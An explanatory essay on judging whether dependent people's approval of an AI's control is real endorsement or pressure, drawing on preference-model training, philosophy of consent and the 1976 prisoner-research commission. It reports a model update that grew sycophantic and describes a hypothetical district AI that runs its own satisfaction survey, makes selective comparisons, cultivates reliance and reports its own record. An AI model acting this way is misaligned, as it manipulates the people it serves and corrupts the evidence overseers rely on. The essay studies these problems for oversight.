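# Judging whether human endorsement of an AI's control is genuine or coerced

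## Why approval by dependent people is hard to read

People often have to judge someone who has power over them, as when a worker fills in a form about a manager or a patient decides whether to leave money to a doctor. Their approval can mean what it appears to mean, or it can come from fear, habit or the other party's persuasion. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence. Some people rely on AI systems for advice, company or running a household, and many of them say they like how the systems do it. It is hard to tell whether they endorse the AI's control over part of their lives or whether their approval reflects only pressure, dependence or the AI's own influence on them.

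An AI's control here means its power to decide or steer matters in people's lives. (Safety researchers also use "AI control" to mean the study of how humans keep AI systems in check, which is a different subject.) Dependent people are those who would lose something important, material or emotional, if the AI withdrew or someone withdrew it. An overseer, such as the company that built the AI or a public body that bought it, has to judge the AI's conduct and decide how much these people's approval counts.

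The overseer observes assent, which means that people say yes or go along, for whatever reason. But the overseer wants to know about endorsement, which is approval that a person holds as their own and would keep after learning how it arose. Mistaking assent for endorsement leaves people under an arrangement they never accepted. It is also a mistake to dismiss people's approval because they are dependent, since this overrides adults who meant what they said and may take from them something they value.

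### Approval signals and how they enter training

An approval signal is any recorded sign of approval: a thumbs-up, a survey answer, a choice between two replies, a petition, or simply continued use. Some of these are deliberate statements and others are only traces of behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a training method built on one such signal, the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply, with each reaction recorded as a 1 or a 0. The paper lists other candidates, including whether a user continues the conversation or returns the next day. It gives three reasons for choosing hearts: they are easy to interpret, they correlate with longer-term satisfaction, and a large service collects enough of them to train on even though users give them sparingly. A return the next day is harder to interpret, because the user may be delighted with the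 chatbot or may no longer be able to manage without it.

Developers use these signals because they have nothing more direct. Nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an AI's replies, so preference data serves as what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a "proxy signal". The standard procedure starts from a language model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two replies, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. From many such picks developers train a second model, the preference model (many papers call it a reward model), which gives every reply a score $r(x,y)$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the usual link between scores and choices:

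$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first reply. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the last step, in which developers tune the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. A habit that earns approval therefore becomes more common, including in conversations with people who never rated anything.

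There is an assumption inside the formula. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace it to a model of choice called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ grows with its expected value to the chooser:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick what they value most; at zero they choose at random. With two replies, $\beta = 1$ and the score in place of $U$, this reduces to the logistic formula above. So the procedure allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random scatter around what people really want. Tan and colleagues object that people depart from the model systematically. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone, even with a bias towards simple explanations, cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying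 to frustrate their own preferences. Ruling it out requires some assumption about how people choose that comes from outside the data.

Pressure is a systematic departure of this kind. If people praise a service because they fear losing it, their answers are all biased in the same direction, and collecting more of them only makes the preference model more confident in the wrong score. This matters much more when the signals come from users who need the system than when they come from a hired rater who compares two replies about holiday plans and has nothing to fear from either.

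Approval also affects which models a company releases. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Before launch, a small group of users tried the new version in A/B tests and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI thought the thumbs data, together with other changes, had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called any use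 of thumbs-up data in training "risky".

Developers have since added other material, such as synthetic examples they generate from written principles. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still plays a central role in this stage of training. It also reports that users gave higher-than-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or choices.

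### How far people now depend on AI

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of distinct people is probably lower, because an earlier company study could count one person several times if they used separate accounts or devices, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

Most of this is ordinary use, which is far from dependence. Personal agents bring use closer to dependence because they act without waiting for a question. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended them in December from a $100-a-month plan to a $20 one. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for apartments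 or spotting a price drop and starting a refund request once the user approves. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half.

There is less direct evidence of dependence. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using software that summarises patterns without showing researchers the raw text. Some heavily reliant users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and some grew distressed about message limits. About a quarter of the reliant group appeared to have no working support from other people. These cases were a small share of the total, and the researchers could not follow anyone over time because they saw only single conversations.

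AI does not yet control whole populations, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it could come to do so without any sudden takeover. According to the paper, economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, people lose the influence it gives them, and their votes and purchases also protect them less as AI shapes culture and opinion. This is a prediction based on incentives, but if it is right, future overseers will have to interpret approval from people with far fewer alternatives than a ChatGPT subscriber has today.

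### A district run by an AI

In a hypothetical district, an AI allocates care visits, home repairs, work shifts and benefits for 1,000 adults. It also runs the satisfaction survey. Everyone answers, and 92% approve. Residents may opt out, but anyone who does loses their place in the care queue. The district council, which oversees the system, has to decide whether the 92% approval is a reason to renew the arrangement.

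One of the 920 people who approved dislikes her shifts. The system that collects her answer also schedules her mother's care, and she ticked "approve" because she believes that disapproving could hurt her mother. Her approval is insincere even if she is wrong about that.

The second man gets his care visit at six in the morning. He used to want a later one, but nobody ever offered it, and over time he stopped wanting it. He now says he is satisfied, and his approval is sincere, but it reflects a lack of alternatives.

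The third person reads the monthly messages in which the AI explains its decisions. The AI compares the district only with places that do worse, and this has convinced her that no better allocation is possible. She also means her answer, but she gives it because of the AI's selective comparisons.

The fourth person waited four months for a wheelchair ramp under the old housing office and got one from the AI in a week. He has read the complaints against the system, knows how it writes its messages, and still wants to keep it. He endorses the AI's control, but his tick looks the same as the other three people's.

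The differences matter because each problem calls for a different check. An anonymous survey run by someone else might get an honest answer from the first resident. It would not help with the second, who is already being honest and might answer differently only after seeing that a later visit is available. The third needs information from a source the AI does not run. The council also cannot discount everyone who resembles the second or third resident, because endorsement depends on whether people would still approve after learning how their approval arose, and some of them would. For example, a man may find out that later visits exist elsewhere and still decide that six o'clock suits him.

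### What one yes is worth

Approval of an AI's control is informative only if people who do not endorse that control would withhold their approval. How informative it is depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which endorsers say yes divided by the rate at which non-endorsers say yes. Multiplying the prior odds of endorsement by this ratio gives the odds after hearing a yes.

Suppose the council starts out thinking a resident is as likely to endorse as not, and suppose 95% of endorsers would say yes. If 90% of non-endorsers would say yes too, the ratio of the two rates is 95/90, or about 1.06, and a yes raises the probability of endorsement from 50% to about 51%. If only 20% of non-endorsers would say yes, the ratio is 4.75, and a yes raises the probability to about 83%.

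The rule also applies to the headline figure. If a share $e$ of residents endorse and a fraction $q$ of non-endorsers say yes, the approval rate is $0.95e + q(1-e)$. Setting this equal to 0.92 and solving for $e$ gives the last column below.

| Non-endorsers who would say yes | Probability of endorsement after one yes, from an even prior | Share of the district that endorses, given 92% approval |
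|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 66% | 93% |
| 80% | 54% | 80% |
| 90% | 51% | 40% |
| 91% | 51% | 25% |

The same survey result could come from a district where nearly everyone endorses the AI's control or from one where three in four people do not. The estimate is fairly stable as long as non-endorsers feel free to say no about half the time. Near the bottom of the table, it becomes so sensitive that a change of one percentage point in $q$ lowers the estimated number of endorsers by 150.

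Asking the same resident again adds little evidence. At a likelihood ratio of 1.06, it would take 29 independent yeses to provide as much evidence as a single yes at 4.75, and one resident's answers would not be independent, because whatever produced the first yes is still present for the second. A thumbs-up, a good survey score and a year of continued use may all result from the same fear.

A refusal is more informative than an approval. Suppose 400 residents endorse the AI's control and 600 do not, but 90% of those 600 say they approve anyway. The 80 people who decline to approve are 60 non-endorsers and 20 endorsers, who are perhaps annoyed about a late repair. If we start with a 50% probability that a resident endorses the AI's control, a refusal lowers it to 33%, while an approval raises it by only about one point.

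Approval under pressure is not by itself a sign of hidden dissent. If endorsers and non-endorsers are about equally likely to say yes, the ratio is near one and a yes should barely change the council's estimate. A yes counts against endorsement only if non-endorsers say it more often than endorsers do. A council with good independent grounds for thinking that most residents endorse the system should still think so after an uninformative survey.

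The council has to estimate $q$ from the circumstances, such as who can see the answers, what happened to people who complained, and what a resident loses by leaving, because the survey cannot measure it. (A US national commission took a similar approach in 1976, when it judged prisoners' consent to medical research partly by the conditions in the prisons.) The estimate will also differ between residents. Someone who needs a care visit every day has a strong reason to say yes whatever she thinks of the system. Her neighbour, who uses it only for repairs and could opt out tomorrow, has much less reason to do so, which makes his yes better evidence of approval.

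## Endorsement compared with acquiescence, satisfaction and deference

The calculation for the district counts each resident as either endorsing the AI's control or not. The council has to know what counts as endorsement before it can estimate how many residents endorse that control.

A resident endorses the AI's control over care visits only if her approval is her own, rather than a reaction she would like to be rid of, and would survive her learning how it arose. She can endorse it without enthusiasm, for example if she thinks the AI is mediocre but still prefers it to a housing officer. She may also have picked up her standards from parents, neighbours and habit, as everyone does. She may never learn how her approval arose, so no record of what she has said or done can establish whether she would still approve if she did.

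Endorsement also has to be of something in particular. Someone may endorse the AI's control over repairs but reject its control over benefits, and "she endorses the AI" doesn't specify which she means.

### Other reasons for the same answer

Acquiescence is going along without approving. A resident whose shifts move to Sundays may say nothing because a complaint would take an evening and probably change nothing. Survey researchers also use the word for the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out. They can detect it when someone agrees both that a service is fair and that it is unfair. Resignation is closer to disapproval. A resigned resident objects to the AI's control but has concluded that it is permanent. Because she has stopped complaining, she is easy to mistake for someone who is content.

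Gratitude is a response to a benefit. The man who got his wheelchair ramp in a week is grateful and also endorses the AI's control, but his neighbour could be just as grateful and still think that no machine should allocate housing money. Gratitude can also keep people quiet, since it feels ungracious to criticise whoever has just helped. Satisfaction with results rises and falls with the latest repairs, while a considered view about who should run the repair service would probably change more slowly.

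Consent is an act that gives permission. A patient who signs a consent form permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault, and her signature can be valid even if she dreads the operation. So people can consent to something without endorsing it. They can also come to endorse something they never consented to, as some residents might if the council moved everyone onto the AI system without asking.

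*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI might follow, including people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, and their interests. A thumbs-up or a year of continued use is mostly evidence of revealed preferences. Endorsement is closer to informed preference, and it can differ from interests because people sometimes knowingly endorse arrangements that are bad for them. If the council finds that the AI's control harms residents, it may have a good reason to step in, but that finding doesn't show that their approval was insincere.

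### Approving of decisions and authorising the AI to make them

People who approve of what an AI has done are judging past decisions, whereas people who authorise it to decide are accepting future ones, including some they will dislike. If a neighbour paints someone's fence while she is out and she loves the colour, she still has not given the neighbour any say over her fence. Conversely, voters whose party loses an election usually accept that the winners may govern, though they disapprove of most of what the winners plan to do.

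Suppose the district's survey asked, "Do you approve of how the AI manages services?" Some residents will take this to be about their visits and repairs, and others will take it to be about whether an AI should be in charge at all. Leave fear aside and assume that everyone answers honestly. Opinion might divide like this:

| | Wants the AI to decide | Wants someone else to decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
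| Likes the results | 480 | 440 | 920 |
| Dislikes the results | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If residents answer based on the results, 92% approve, but only 50% do if they answer about authority. The council can therefore get a 92% approval rate when residents answer honestly, even though half the adults in the district want someone else to decide. If residents interpret the question differently from one another, the figure could fall anywhere between 50% and 92%, and the council cannot infer either opinion from it.

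The council can easily fix this by asking whether care visits have suited people this month, and then asking separately who should have the final say over them, with the AI, a council officer and the resident as possible answers. It should repeat the second question for each type of decision, because people who are happy for an AI to book a plumber may not want it to stop their benefits. It also helps to ask whether residents would want a way to overturn a decision, because many of those willing to let the AI decide may be willing only if they have one.

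Preference data has the same gap, because a rater who picks the better of two replies is comparing how the AI handled a request. Unless one of the replies hands the decision back to the user, the choice doesn't show whether the rater thinks the AI should have been deciding. A preference model trained on millions of such choices could predict very well which decisions people like and still contain almost no information about which ones they want to make themselves.

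Allocation raises a further difficulty, because a resident can authorise the AI to arrange her own visits but cannot authorise it to put her ahead of or behind other people. For such questions, Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. On that view, the council needs more than many residents who are each content with their place in the queue.

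### Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts

The definition of endorsement requires that approval be a person's own, and philosophers disagree about what makes it so. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, such as a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as the wish not to want cigarettes. He emphasizes second-order volitions, which are second-order desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A therapist who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if she wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, but doesn't want to act on it.

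Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him like an outside force. The willing addict has the same craving and is no more able to resist it, but he is glad to have it and would try to bring it back if it started to fade. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will even though he could not have stopped. On this account, a person's desire is their own if they want to be moved by it.

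Two men might ask an AI assistant every morning how to plan their day, and both would struggle without it. One is annoyed with himself and keeps meaning to give it up. The other finds planning tedious and is glad the assistant does it for him. Their usage logs are identical, but on Frankfurt's account only the second man's reliance is his own, because he doesn't want to stop, even though he would find it hard to.

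Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has desires but does not care which of them he acts on. Few adults are like this about everything, but many people have probably never considered whether they want to be someone who asks an AI what to cook. They neither endorse the habit nor reject it. If a survey offers only "approve" and "disapprove", they have to choose, and most will presumably choose the answer that fits what they already do.

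Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If a first-order desire can fail to be truly mine, so can a second-order desire, and appealing to a third order just moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to a desire, and later that it is enough to be satisfied with the desire, in the sense of having no wish to change it. This may be right about ordinary people in ordinary circumstances, but a persuasive AI could also cause someone to have no wish to change a desire.

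Suppose the district's AI fills its monthly messages with praise for residents who have "let go of small decisions". After a year, one resident wants to rely on it and is proud of wanting to. By Frankfurt's test, her reliance is her own, although the AI produced both the desire and the pride. Frankfurt accepted this consequence because he thought what matters is how a person's desires fit together now, regardless of who produced them. Other philosophers also require that the desires were formed in the right way. Bernard Williams's critical theory principle discounts people's acceptance of a power's justification if the power produced that acceptance.

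The definition of endorsement used here is stricter than Frankfurt's but allows some outside influence. The resident does not endorse the AI's control if an honest account of the messages would change her mind. If she reads it, isn't bothered and carries on as before, she probably does. The definition gives the wrong result if the AI has prepared her for such an account, for instance by warning her that jealous outsiders would one day call her manipulated. But a rule that disqualified every influenced desire would also disqualify those of the wheelchair user, whose views were strongly shaped by his upbringing and by four months of waiting for the old housing office.

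### Deferring to a doctor and to an AI

Deference is harder to classify because people who defer often have no opinion about the decision. A woman with a heart condition takes a drug because her cardiologist told her to. She can't explain how it works and hasn't read the trials, and she would be in serious trouble if he refused to see her again. She depends on him more than most people depend on an AI, yet hardly anyone would call her approval of the treatment worthless.

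Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) explains why this kind of obedience can be reasonable. Under Raz's "normal justification thesis", the cardiologist has authority over her if she is likely to follow her own reasons better by accepting his directives than by weighing those reasons herself. These must be reasons that already apply to her, such as staying alive and being alert enough to work, and he is supposed to base his directives on them rather than on his own convenience.

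Raz adds that an authority's directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than being added to them as one more reason. Suppose the cardiologist picks the better of two treatments 90% of the time, the patient would pick it 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 42% of cases, and he will be right in about six out of seven of those. If she always follows him, she gets the better treatment 90% of the time. If she overrules him whenever they disagree, she gets it 60% of the time, the same as if she had never consulted him.

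This authority covers her heart medication but not her divorce. Raz also excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Most people would not let someone else choose whom they marry, even someone demonstrably better at choosing. For the district, this suggests that a strong record on boiler repairs does little to justify letting the AI choose who shares a flat with whom.

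Raz's test is about whether authority is justified, and a person can defer sincerely to someone who fails it, such as a charming quack. Her deference amounts to endorsement only if she would keep deferring after learning where her trust came from. The cardiologist's patient probably would. Her trust rests on a licensing exam, a regulator who can revoke his licence, a pharmacist who checks his prescriptions and the fact that she can now climb the stairs. He controls none of these, so learning that her trust rests on them would give her more reason to trust him.

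The district's AI, by contrast, schedules the repairs, decides when each one counts as finished, keeps the complaint log and reports that it finished 97% of repairs within a week. A resident who trusts it on that basis resembles the driver in a 2000 paper by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. The driver believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and after enough of these matches she concludes that the gauge is accurate. But she has never checked the tank any other way, and a broken gauge would have given her the same perfect record.

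If the AI actually chose correctly only half the time, a resident who could manage 60% alone would choose correctly less often by deferring to it, and she would not learn this from its report. She could ask it whether it is reliable, but it would also choose which facts to include in its answer. After deferring for a long time, she may be less able to notice a problem, and Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) treats the undermining of people's judgement as a harm worth measuring.

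Doctors also supply some of the evidence for their own reliability, as when a surgeon tells a patient that the operation went well. And residents can check part of the AI's record. The wheelchair user knows that his ramp arrived, but he cannot see whether someone in greater need waited longer because of it, or what a council officer would have done with the same budget. So he has good grounds for deferring to the AI on the speed of his own repairs, but much weaker grounds on the fairness of the whole allocation. An outside auditor with access to the repair records could give him a better basis for judging that fairness, though he would be just as dependent on the AI.

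### How developers state the standard

Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to describe the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and to train them. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should avoid flattery and should not foster reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest. They describe acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can provide it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

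Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled. This is close to Frankfurt's contrast between the addicts. But the same passage contains other standards that can conflict with reflective endorsement. A person might, after careful thought, endorse a reliance that is against her interest. They also hope that people will leave conversations "feeling better off", which is satisfaction, and flattery can produce that too. They try to limit how far Claude can override people by warning against paternalism and moralising. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concern but should then try to fix it the user's way.

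OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. One of the revised Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like it.

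The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to endorsement. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to more time to think. In OpenAI's example, a user may regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made. That rule does a lot to protect people whose approval is real, because without it a model could justify overriding almost anyone by claiming "you would not endorse this on reflection".

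Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The angry email example has this problem, since most people already know they might regret sending one. A harder case is a lonely man who calmly tells his assistant, month after month, that he prefers its company to his sister's. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude would keep him company and encourage other relationships. Under OpenAI's, the model would raise what he may have overlooked and leave the choice to him. Neither piece of guidance specifies how many times he must calmly repeat his answer before it counts as reflection.

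Both companies present their standards as aims. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Even a better-trained model would still have to judge for itself, during a conversation, whether the user's reliance on it is acceptable. That may be unavoidable, since nobody else is present, but an overseer should not treat the model's judgement as independent evidence that people endorse its control.

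### Testing what people would endorse on reflection

If "on reflection" means after unlimited time, with every relevant fact and no errors of reasoning, nobody has ever been in that position, and we can only imagine what people would say. The council can test a more modest version by asking residents for their views after an amount of reflection that real people can manage, such as reading an independent account of how the AI writes its messages, seeing what other districts offer and having a week to think.

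For example, the council could take 400 residents who approved, split them at random into two groups of 200, and give one group the independent account. A week later, an outside interviewer asks everyone again. Suppose 90% of the group without the account still approve, compared with 70% of the group that read it. The gap suggests that about 20% of approvers approved only because they did not know what the account says, with a margin of error of roughly eight points. The comparison group is necessary because some people change their answers from week to week for no particular reason.

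This would not identify which residents endorse the AI's control. Nor would it detect approval given out of fear, because a frightened resident can read the account and still tick "approve". The account could also be slanted. To test for this, the council could ask a critic and a supporter of the system to write separate versions and give them to different groups. If approval depends heavily on who wrote the version people read, the experiment mostly measures persuasion.

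A deeper objection is that people may have no hidden preference to uncover. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that preferences change over time and between contexts. The man whose care visit comes at six in the morning may have no view about a nine o'clock visit until someone offers him one. His answer would then be a new judgement, and the council should not report it as something he had thought all along. It would still be better evidence than his old answer, because he would have formed it with both options available.

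Developers could also test whether their models accurately predict what people will want after reflection. For example, before a user sleeps on an angry email, the assistant could record its estimate of the chance that he will still want to send it in the morning. By comparing thousands of these estimates with what users decided, the developer would learn how accurate the forecasts were. This test works for small decisions that come up often and resolve quickly. It would be far less informative about whether someone would endorse ten years of AI-run care, because by the time she could answer, the arrangement would have shaped both her and her alternatives.

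An overseer also has to decide in advance when reflection is over. The wheelchair user has read the complaints and still wants to keep the system. If the council keeps sending him and other residents critical leaflets until they waver, it will eventually be able to show that hardly anyone endorses anything. It should decide beforehand what information residents will receive and how long they will have to consider it, and then take a final yes as seriously as a no.

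## Consent in prison: judging the conditions as well as the answer

Time and honest information do not help a resident who is afraid to say no. Medical researchers faced this problem in American prisons, where drug companies tested new products on men, nearly all of whom said they were glad to take part. The people who had to decide whether to trust those answers studied conditions in the prisons at least as closely as the answers themselves.

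### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion means getting someone to comply by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. A mugger who demands money at knifepoint and a baker who demands money for bread both attach a condition to something the other person wants. But someone who refuses the mugger ends up worse off than if the two had never met, while someone who refuses the baker is back where he started. Philosophers call this point of comparison the baseline. A proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves a person below the baseline, and an offer if refusing leaves them at the baseline and accepting takes them above it.

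Robert Nozick showed in his 1969 essay *Coercion* that it can be hard to choose the baseline for telling a threat from an offer. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since refusing only brings the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so by this test the owner is threatening him.

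In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer relies on the moral baseline throughout and adds a further condition. He argues that a proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to giving in. A surgeon may tell a man with gangrene that he will die unless she amputates his leg. He has no reasonable alternative, but she isn't coercing him, because she did not cause the gangrene and would not wrong him by accepting his refusal. His consent is therefore valid, and a surgeon who disregarded it because he "had no choice" would be leaving him to die.

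An offer to someone with terrible options isn't necessarily coercive, though a third party may still be wronging them. If a prison keeps men hungry and a drug company pays them enough to buy food for joining its trials, the company isn't coercing them, but the prison is withholding food it owes them. If the prison keeps them hungry in order to fill the trials, the prison is coercing them and the company is profiting from it.

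In the district, residents who opt out of the AI's control lose their place in the care queue. This is a threat if the council owes them care visits no matter who schedules them. If the visits are an extra that only the AI's savings made possible, it is an offer, and perhaps a generous one. The council should also check whether the ordinary service has got worse since the AI arrived, because even a poor offer can look generous when the alternative no longer works.

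The council can't check only for coercion, though. Nobody threatened the woman who approved because she feared for her mother's care, so nobody coerced her, but her yes is still nearly worthless as evidence. A finding of coercion means that someone did wrong and that the permission they obtained may not count. The value of her answer as evidence depends on whether she felt able to give a different one.

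### The prisoners who wanted the research to continue

American researchers seldom used prisoners in studies that offered the prisoners no medical benefit until the Second World War, when large numbers volunteered for studies of malaria and other infections. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required more safety testing of new drugs. Drug companies did much of their phase 1 testing in prisons. Phase 1 is the earliest stage, in which healthy volunteers take a drug so that researchers can learn how toxic it is and what dose is safe. An industry survey found that 14 companies had run phase 1 tests on nearly 3,600 prisoners in 1975.

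By then the practice was controversial, and Congress told a new body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, to find out, among other things, whether prisoners were free to refuse. The commission published its findings in *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976). On 14 November 1975 its members visited the State Prison of Southern Michigan at Jackson, the largest penitentiary in the country, where the drug companies Parke-Davis and Upjohn had built their own research buildings. About 800 of the 5,200 prisoners were in the volunteer pool. Researchers did not recruit in person. New arrivals received written information, and anyone interested had to ask. The pay was roughly the same as in the prison workshops, and members were told that nothing about the trials went into a man's official record, so the parole board would not know.

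The Commission's staff chose names from the master list, including men who had never joined a trial. The members talked to 80 who accepted, some alone and some in groups. When the members asked whether research in prisons should stop, everyone said no. The participants generally rejected the idea that anyone had coerced them. They mentioned better living conditions, a good medical examination and the wish to do something useful, but their main reason for taking part was clearly money, and their strongest complaint was that the trials did not pay more.

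The unanimous answer is unlikely to be an accident of which 80 men were chosen. If 5% of the men had been ready to say that research should stop, and they answered independently, the chance that none of the 80 would say so was about 2%. But this calculation leaves out men who wanted the research to stop and were unwilling to say so, and the evidence on whether the men felt free to speak is mixed. They told official visitors that the prison authorities excluded people arbitrarily, which suggests they were not too frightened to criticise. But a man who said the programme should end risked losing it, a risk he would not run by asking for higher pay.

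Visits to two prison behaviour programmes show how hard it is to interpret praise without knowing the setting. At Walla Walla in Washington State, difficult prisoners began in an isolation cell and came out when they agreed to follow the unit's rules. A man who broke the rules went back to isolation, and the other prisoners decided when he could return. Leaving for the main prison was dangerous because men there regarded the unit's members as informers. The Commission's visitors heard "only the highest praise". At Marquette in Michigan, prisoners earned privileges with tokens for good behaviour, and they called the programme "just another lock-up". Walla Walla may have been better, but even a man who hated it had strong reasons to praise it. The complaints at Marquette are easier to believe because prisoners earned no tokens by making them.

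The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center collected more systematic evidence in early 1976. It questioned researchers on 41 studies and members of review committees at five prisons, and interviewed 181 prisoners who had taken part in research at four of them. Nearly all of these prisoners said they had participated voluntarily and the information they received was correct and easy to understand. About a third had expected some risk, and about 90% would take part again. But many of the consent forms were hard to read, and the hardest tended to be for projects that researchers considered riskier, although every project was also explained aloud.

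The survey also included 45 prisoners at two prisons who had not taken part in the research, at least not recently. They were less favourable on average than participants, and some strongly opposed the research because they feared harm or distrusted the researchers. These opponents, whom a survey of participants alone would have missed, were able to tell an interviewer that they objected, at least to a programme they did not depend on.

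If desperation had driven men into the trials, the worst off should have volunteered most. At Jackson, however, black prisoners made up only about 31% of the volunteer pool, compared with almost 68% of the prisoners outside it, and men from the prison's two honour blocks were strikingly common among the volunteers. Some prisoners also volunteered after release, when they were no longer confined. John Arnold, who had tested drugs in prisons for 29 years, had recently opened a centre for free volunteers in Kansas City. About 60% of his latest 150 subjects were former prisoners, and between 5% and 10% had been in his prison studies. However, most of the centre's volunteers had no regular work, so money was still a pressure, and the figures leave out former subjects who never came back.

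### The Commission's argument

The Commission accepted that prisoners, in nearly all instances, considered their participation voluntary and wanted the research to continue. It nonetheless concluded that prisons lacked the conditions for "a sufficiently high degree of voluntariness and openness". Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Respecting people normally means letting them act on their deliberate choices, and prisoners keep every choice that the law has not explicitly taken from them.
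2. When people regularly do things they would avoid if they were stronger or better off, respect means protecting them from whatever seems to compel them.
3. Prisoners live in social and economic deprivation that compromises their freedom, even though they say they act freely.
4. It is unjust to put burdens on people because they are captive and easy to reach.
5. Prisons are closed institutions, so officials can abuse their authority without outsiders finding out.
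6. Research that does not aim to benefit the prisoners themselves should therefore go ahead only where someone has shown that a particular prison has overcome these problems.

None of this implies the men at Jackson were lying. The argument rests mainly on the idea that people need protection from choices they would avoid in better circumstances. There was some evidence that people in better circumstances would avoid these choices. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* describes a 1968 study in which professionals such as doctors and lawyers were more reluctant than prisoners to join experiments with pathogens or toxins. The prisoners said taking part gave them a protected position and contact with doctors who cared about them.

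But the same idea would condemn a great deal of ordinary work, since most people would give up night shifts or mining if they had enough money. Judging by Arnold's accident insurance rates, phase 1 testing was only slightly riskier than office secretarial work and a ninth as risky as mining. The philosopher Marx Wartofsky, who wrote a paper for the Commission, replied that a miner's danger is a by-product of digging coal, whereas a test subject sells exposure to danger. That difference may explain why many people find paid testing disturbing, but it does not make the subject's choice less free than the miner's.

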